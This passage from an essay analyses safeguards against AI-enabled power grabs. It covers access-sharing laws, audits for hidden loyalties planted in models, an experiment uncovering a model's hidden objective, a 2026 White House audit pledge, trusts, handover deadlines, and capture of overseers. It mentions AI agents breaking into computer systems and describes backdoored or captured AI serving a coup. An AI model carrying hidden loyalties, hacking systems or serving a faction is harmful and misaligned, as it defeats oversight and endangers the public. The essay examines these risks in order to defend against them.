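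To work well, this law would need rules on quantity, timing and price. If the company ran a million copies of its best model and sold only enough computing time to run ten thousand, its customers would have equally good AI but only a hundredth as much of it. A delay would also weaken the law, since a month of private use could bring many months of progress once AI had sped up research. A high enough price could keep nearly everyone from buying.

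Some models are also too dangerous to sell to everyone. Anthropic restricted Mythos for two months because it was good at hacking. Under a strict version of Cotra's law, Anthropic would have had to either sell the model to everyone, including criminals, or not use it at all, even to repair its own software.

Davidson and colleagues would share different AI abilities with different people. They want nearly everyone to have AI that is good at strategy, because such AI does the most harm when only one side has it. Defenders of important systems would get hacking tools before anybody else, and several monitors would watch for any defender who exploited a flaw instead of reporting it. Military abilities would go to few people, and several government bodies would oversee their development and use. If an ability is too risky to make public, they would still disclose it to auditors and to legislators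 from all the major parties.

They also recommend that armed forces develop their systems with AI from several independent companies, to make it harder for a secret loyalty in one company's AI to spread to every system. This could backfire if the machines were simply divided among the companies. Davidson has argued that a tenth of an army's machines might be enough for a coup if the rest had orders to do nothing. If three companies each supplied a third of the machines, any one of them would control more than that. It would be safer for each company's AI to check the others' work on every machine, so that a hidden loyalty would have to get past all of them.

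Sharing access is probably the best protection against a faction, because colleagues and outsiders would keep the means to resist it. It also makes coercion less rewarding, since someone who coerced one set of directors would only gain access that others also have. But the directors of a pivotal act want to stop others from having dangerous AI, which they can't do if they share everything.

### Auditors and the people who pay them

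Both of Cotra's proposals need a third party to check that companies comply. Davidson and colleagues want auditors to look for secret loyalties too, and to have access to a model's inner workings, its training data and ideally the code that trained it. They cite an experiment in which researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked several teams to find it. Teams that could examine the training data succeeded, and a team that could only question the model failed.

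Auditors would have an easier job if the company split training among three teams. One would write the rules for the model's behaviour, another would turn them into training data, and a third would train the model. It would then be hard for one person to insert a hidden loyalty alone, though two people who review each other's code could still conspire to do it. After training, the company would calculate a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anybody alters the model, and store copies in several places. The fingerprint would reveal later tampering, but not a loyalty inserted during training.

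In the invented case, an auditor who examined only the model would not notice the unfair list of training sites. To detect drift, an auditor would have to read the orders and their attachments and compare them with the directors' announced aims. The auditor would also have to be able to publish the result.

The auditor's independence also matters, as an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat showed. Industrial plants there had been choosing and paying the auditors who measured their pollution, and a suspicious number of readings fell just below the legal limit. For a random half of 473 plants, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to assign auditors at random, pay them from a common fund and have other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors became about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants reduced their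 pollution. An AI project is much harder to measure than a factory's pollution, but this is unusually good evidence that who chooses and pays an auditor affects what the auditor reports.

### The White House commitment

On 29 September 2026 the leaders of the main American AI companies promised to accept audits. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the signatories as President Trump, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk for xAI. Each company would put "robust internal controls" in place, work with an independent external auditor to assess whether those controls were effective, and set up a committee of its own board to consider the auditor's reports.

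The commitment is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", and the signatories wrote that it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that the White House announced no way to enforce it and that Trump continued to oppose federal legislation. Trump said he would name someone to oversee the agreement, and suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise".

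A weak promise can still be useful. Zuckerberg described this one as a start, and if a company lets auditors in and later shuts them out, investors and legislators can ask why. Voluntary standards sometimes become law. But Anthropic replaced its own, more specific promise to pause when that promise became inconvenient, and nobody could compel the company to keep it.

The commitment also deals mostly with misbehaving models rather than self-interested directors. Duball reports that the internal controls are meant to monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned, and to stop them from breaking into computer systems. These aims are sensible after a summer in which AI agents broke into such systems, but the controls would not stop an obedient model from carrying out a self-interested order. The auditors report their findings to a committee of the company's own board, whose members may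 be among the directors who need watching. The arrangement also does nothing to restrain a president, because the president would choose the overseer.

### Boards, trusts and deadlines

Anthropic has tried to give some control over its board to people with no financial stake in the company. Under the arrangement it described in 2023, a Long-Term Benefit Trust with five trustees, none of whom may own shares in Anthropic, would gradually gain the right to choose a majority of the board. The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. They are separate from the company's board and have a different job, unlike the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit, most of whom also sit on the board of its business.

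The Trust could protect well against drift caused by money. If the company's leaders wanted to postpone a handover because delay was profitable, the trustees could replace the directors who agreed with them. But Anthropic allowed a large enough majority of shareholders to change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The company presented this rule as a safeguard in case the experiment went wrong, and trustees who could never be overruled would create their own lock-in problem. The rule also means that, if enough investors agreed, they could weaken the Trust that was meant to balance their interests.

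The trustees' votes would matter only if they took effect in the company's systems. OpenAI's board used its legal right to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023, but he was back within five days. Trustees would be in a stronger position if the AI stopped accepting a dismissed director's orders as soon as they had voted, and if they could check for themselves that it had.

A fixed date for the handover addresses drift more directly. The directors have to ask to stay past it, whereas without a date they stay in power by doing nothing, and people who want them to leave have to win an argument. Legislators often use such dates for emergency powers, with mixed results. In 2001 the United States Congress set sixteen of the Patriot Act's surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005. After two short extensions, it made fourteen of them permanent in March 2006.

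The Panama Canal is a more encouraging case. In 1977 the United States agreed by treaty to give Panama the canal at noon on 31 December 1999, and the Senate approved the treaty with one vote to spare. American troops invaded Panama in December 1989 and overthrew its ruler. The United States could easily have kept the canal then, but still handed it over on time.

The treaty gave Panama 20 years to prepare. Panamanians joined the body that ran the canal and took over more and more of the work, and a Panamanian became its chief administrator in 1990. The directors of the invented company justified staying by saying that their successor wasn't ready, but by 1999 nobody could plausibly say that about Panama. The United States also gave up less than those directors would. It remained by far the stronger country, and it kept a permanent right to defend the canal's neutrality.

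The designers of an AI project could make a deadline harder to ignore by having the system reject the directors' orders after that date unless an outside body had renewed their authority. But if the successor had collapsed by then, nobody would be guarding against dangerous AI. It would be safer to name a second successor at the start and let both work alongside the directors from the first year. Directors who control training could still remove the deadline from the system before it arrived, so someone else would have to control changes to the system.

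### Who controls the safeguards?

Each of these protections takes some power from the directors and gives it to someone else, who could also misuse it. Early in 1923 Lenin proposed to enlarge the Soviet party's Central Control Commission and merge it with the state inspectorate. He wanted the Commission's members to attend Politburo meetings and check the Politburo's papers without being intimidated by anyone, including Stalin, the General Secretary. The party adopted a version of the plan that April and put Stalin's ally Valerian Kuibyshev in charge. In November 1927 the Commission joined the Central Committee in expelling Trotsky and Zinoviev from the party.

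A president today could use the same method with AI. He could announce, correctly, that a company's directors might use their AI to seize power, and send in inspectors chosen for their loyalty to him. The inspectors would have access to the company's models, training code and records of what every customer had asked. Davidson and colleagues suggest that AI systems should alert independent people when somebody asks for help with a coup. If the president's supporters received the alerts and wrote the definition of a coup, the system could report the opposition for planning a general strike.

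Even sincere officials may seek more power, because people who fear that the other side will seize power often conclude that their own side needs more of it. Davidson and colleagues therefore warn against merging the AI companies into a single government project unless doing so is necessary to reduce some other risk. Such a project would have a large lead over others, and outsiders would struggle to examine its work or stop it.

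Dividing the safeguards among people who don't trust one another reduces this danger. A court could appoint the auditors, the legislature could pay them, and opposition parties could see the same reports as the government. The president would then need to capture several institutions. But this arrangement would cause delays, and many more people would know the project's secrets, so a foreign government would have more people to bribe or threaten.

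Davidson and colleagues admit that somebody determined to take power might still remove the safeguards one at a time, but they give reasons to expect the safeguards to help anyway. Removing a safeguard that several powerful groups rely on would alert those groups. Some leaders may also be people who would never plan a coup but might carry one out if they learned from an unrestricted AI how easy it was. Rules that keep them from using such an AI could prevent that.

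In April 2025, that report gave a company's terms of service as one example of a safeguard that would be hard to remove, because a government could not change them unilaterally. Within a year, however, the Pentagon had shown that it could punish a company for keeping its terms. The case for contracts as a safeguard now depends more on whether courts and legislators will protect companies that refuse, and on whether several suppliers will insist on the same limits.

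Davidson and colleagues also see some hope in companies and countries agreeing on rules before anyone knows who will win. While several of them are close together, each has reason to fear that another will get decisive AI, so each could gain from rules that would bind the winner. The executives at the White House in September 2026 were in roughly that position. If one of their companies pulls far ahead, its directors will have much less reason to agree, because they will know that the rules would bind only them.
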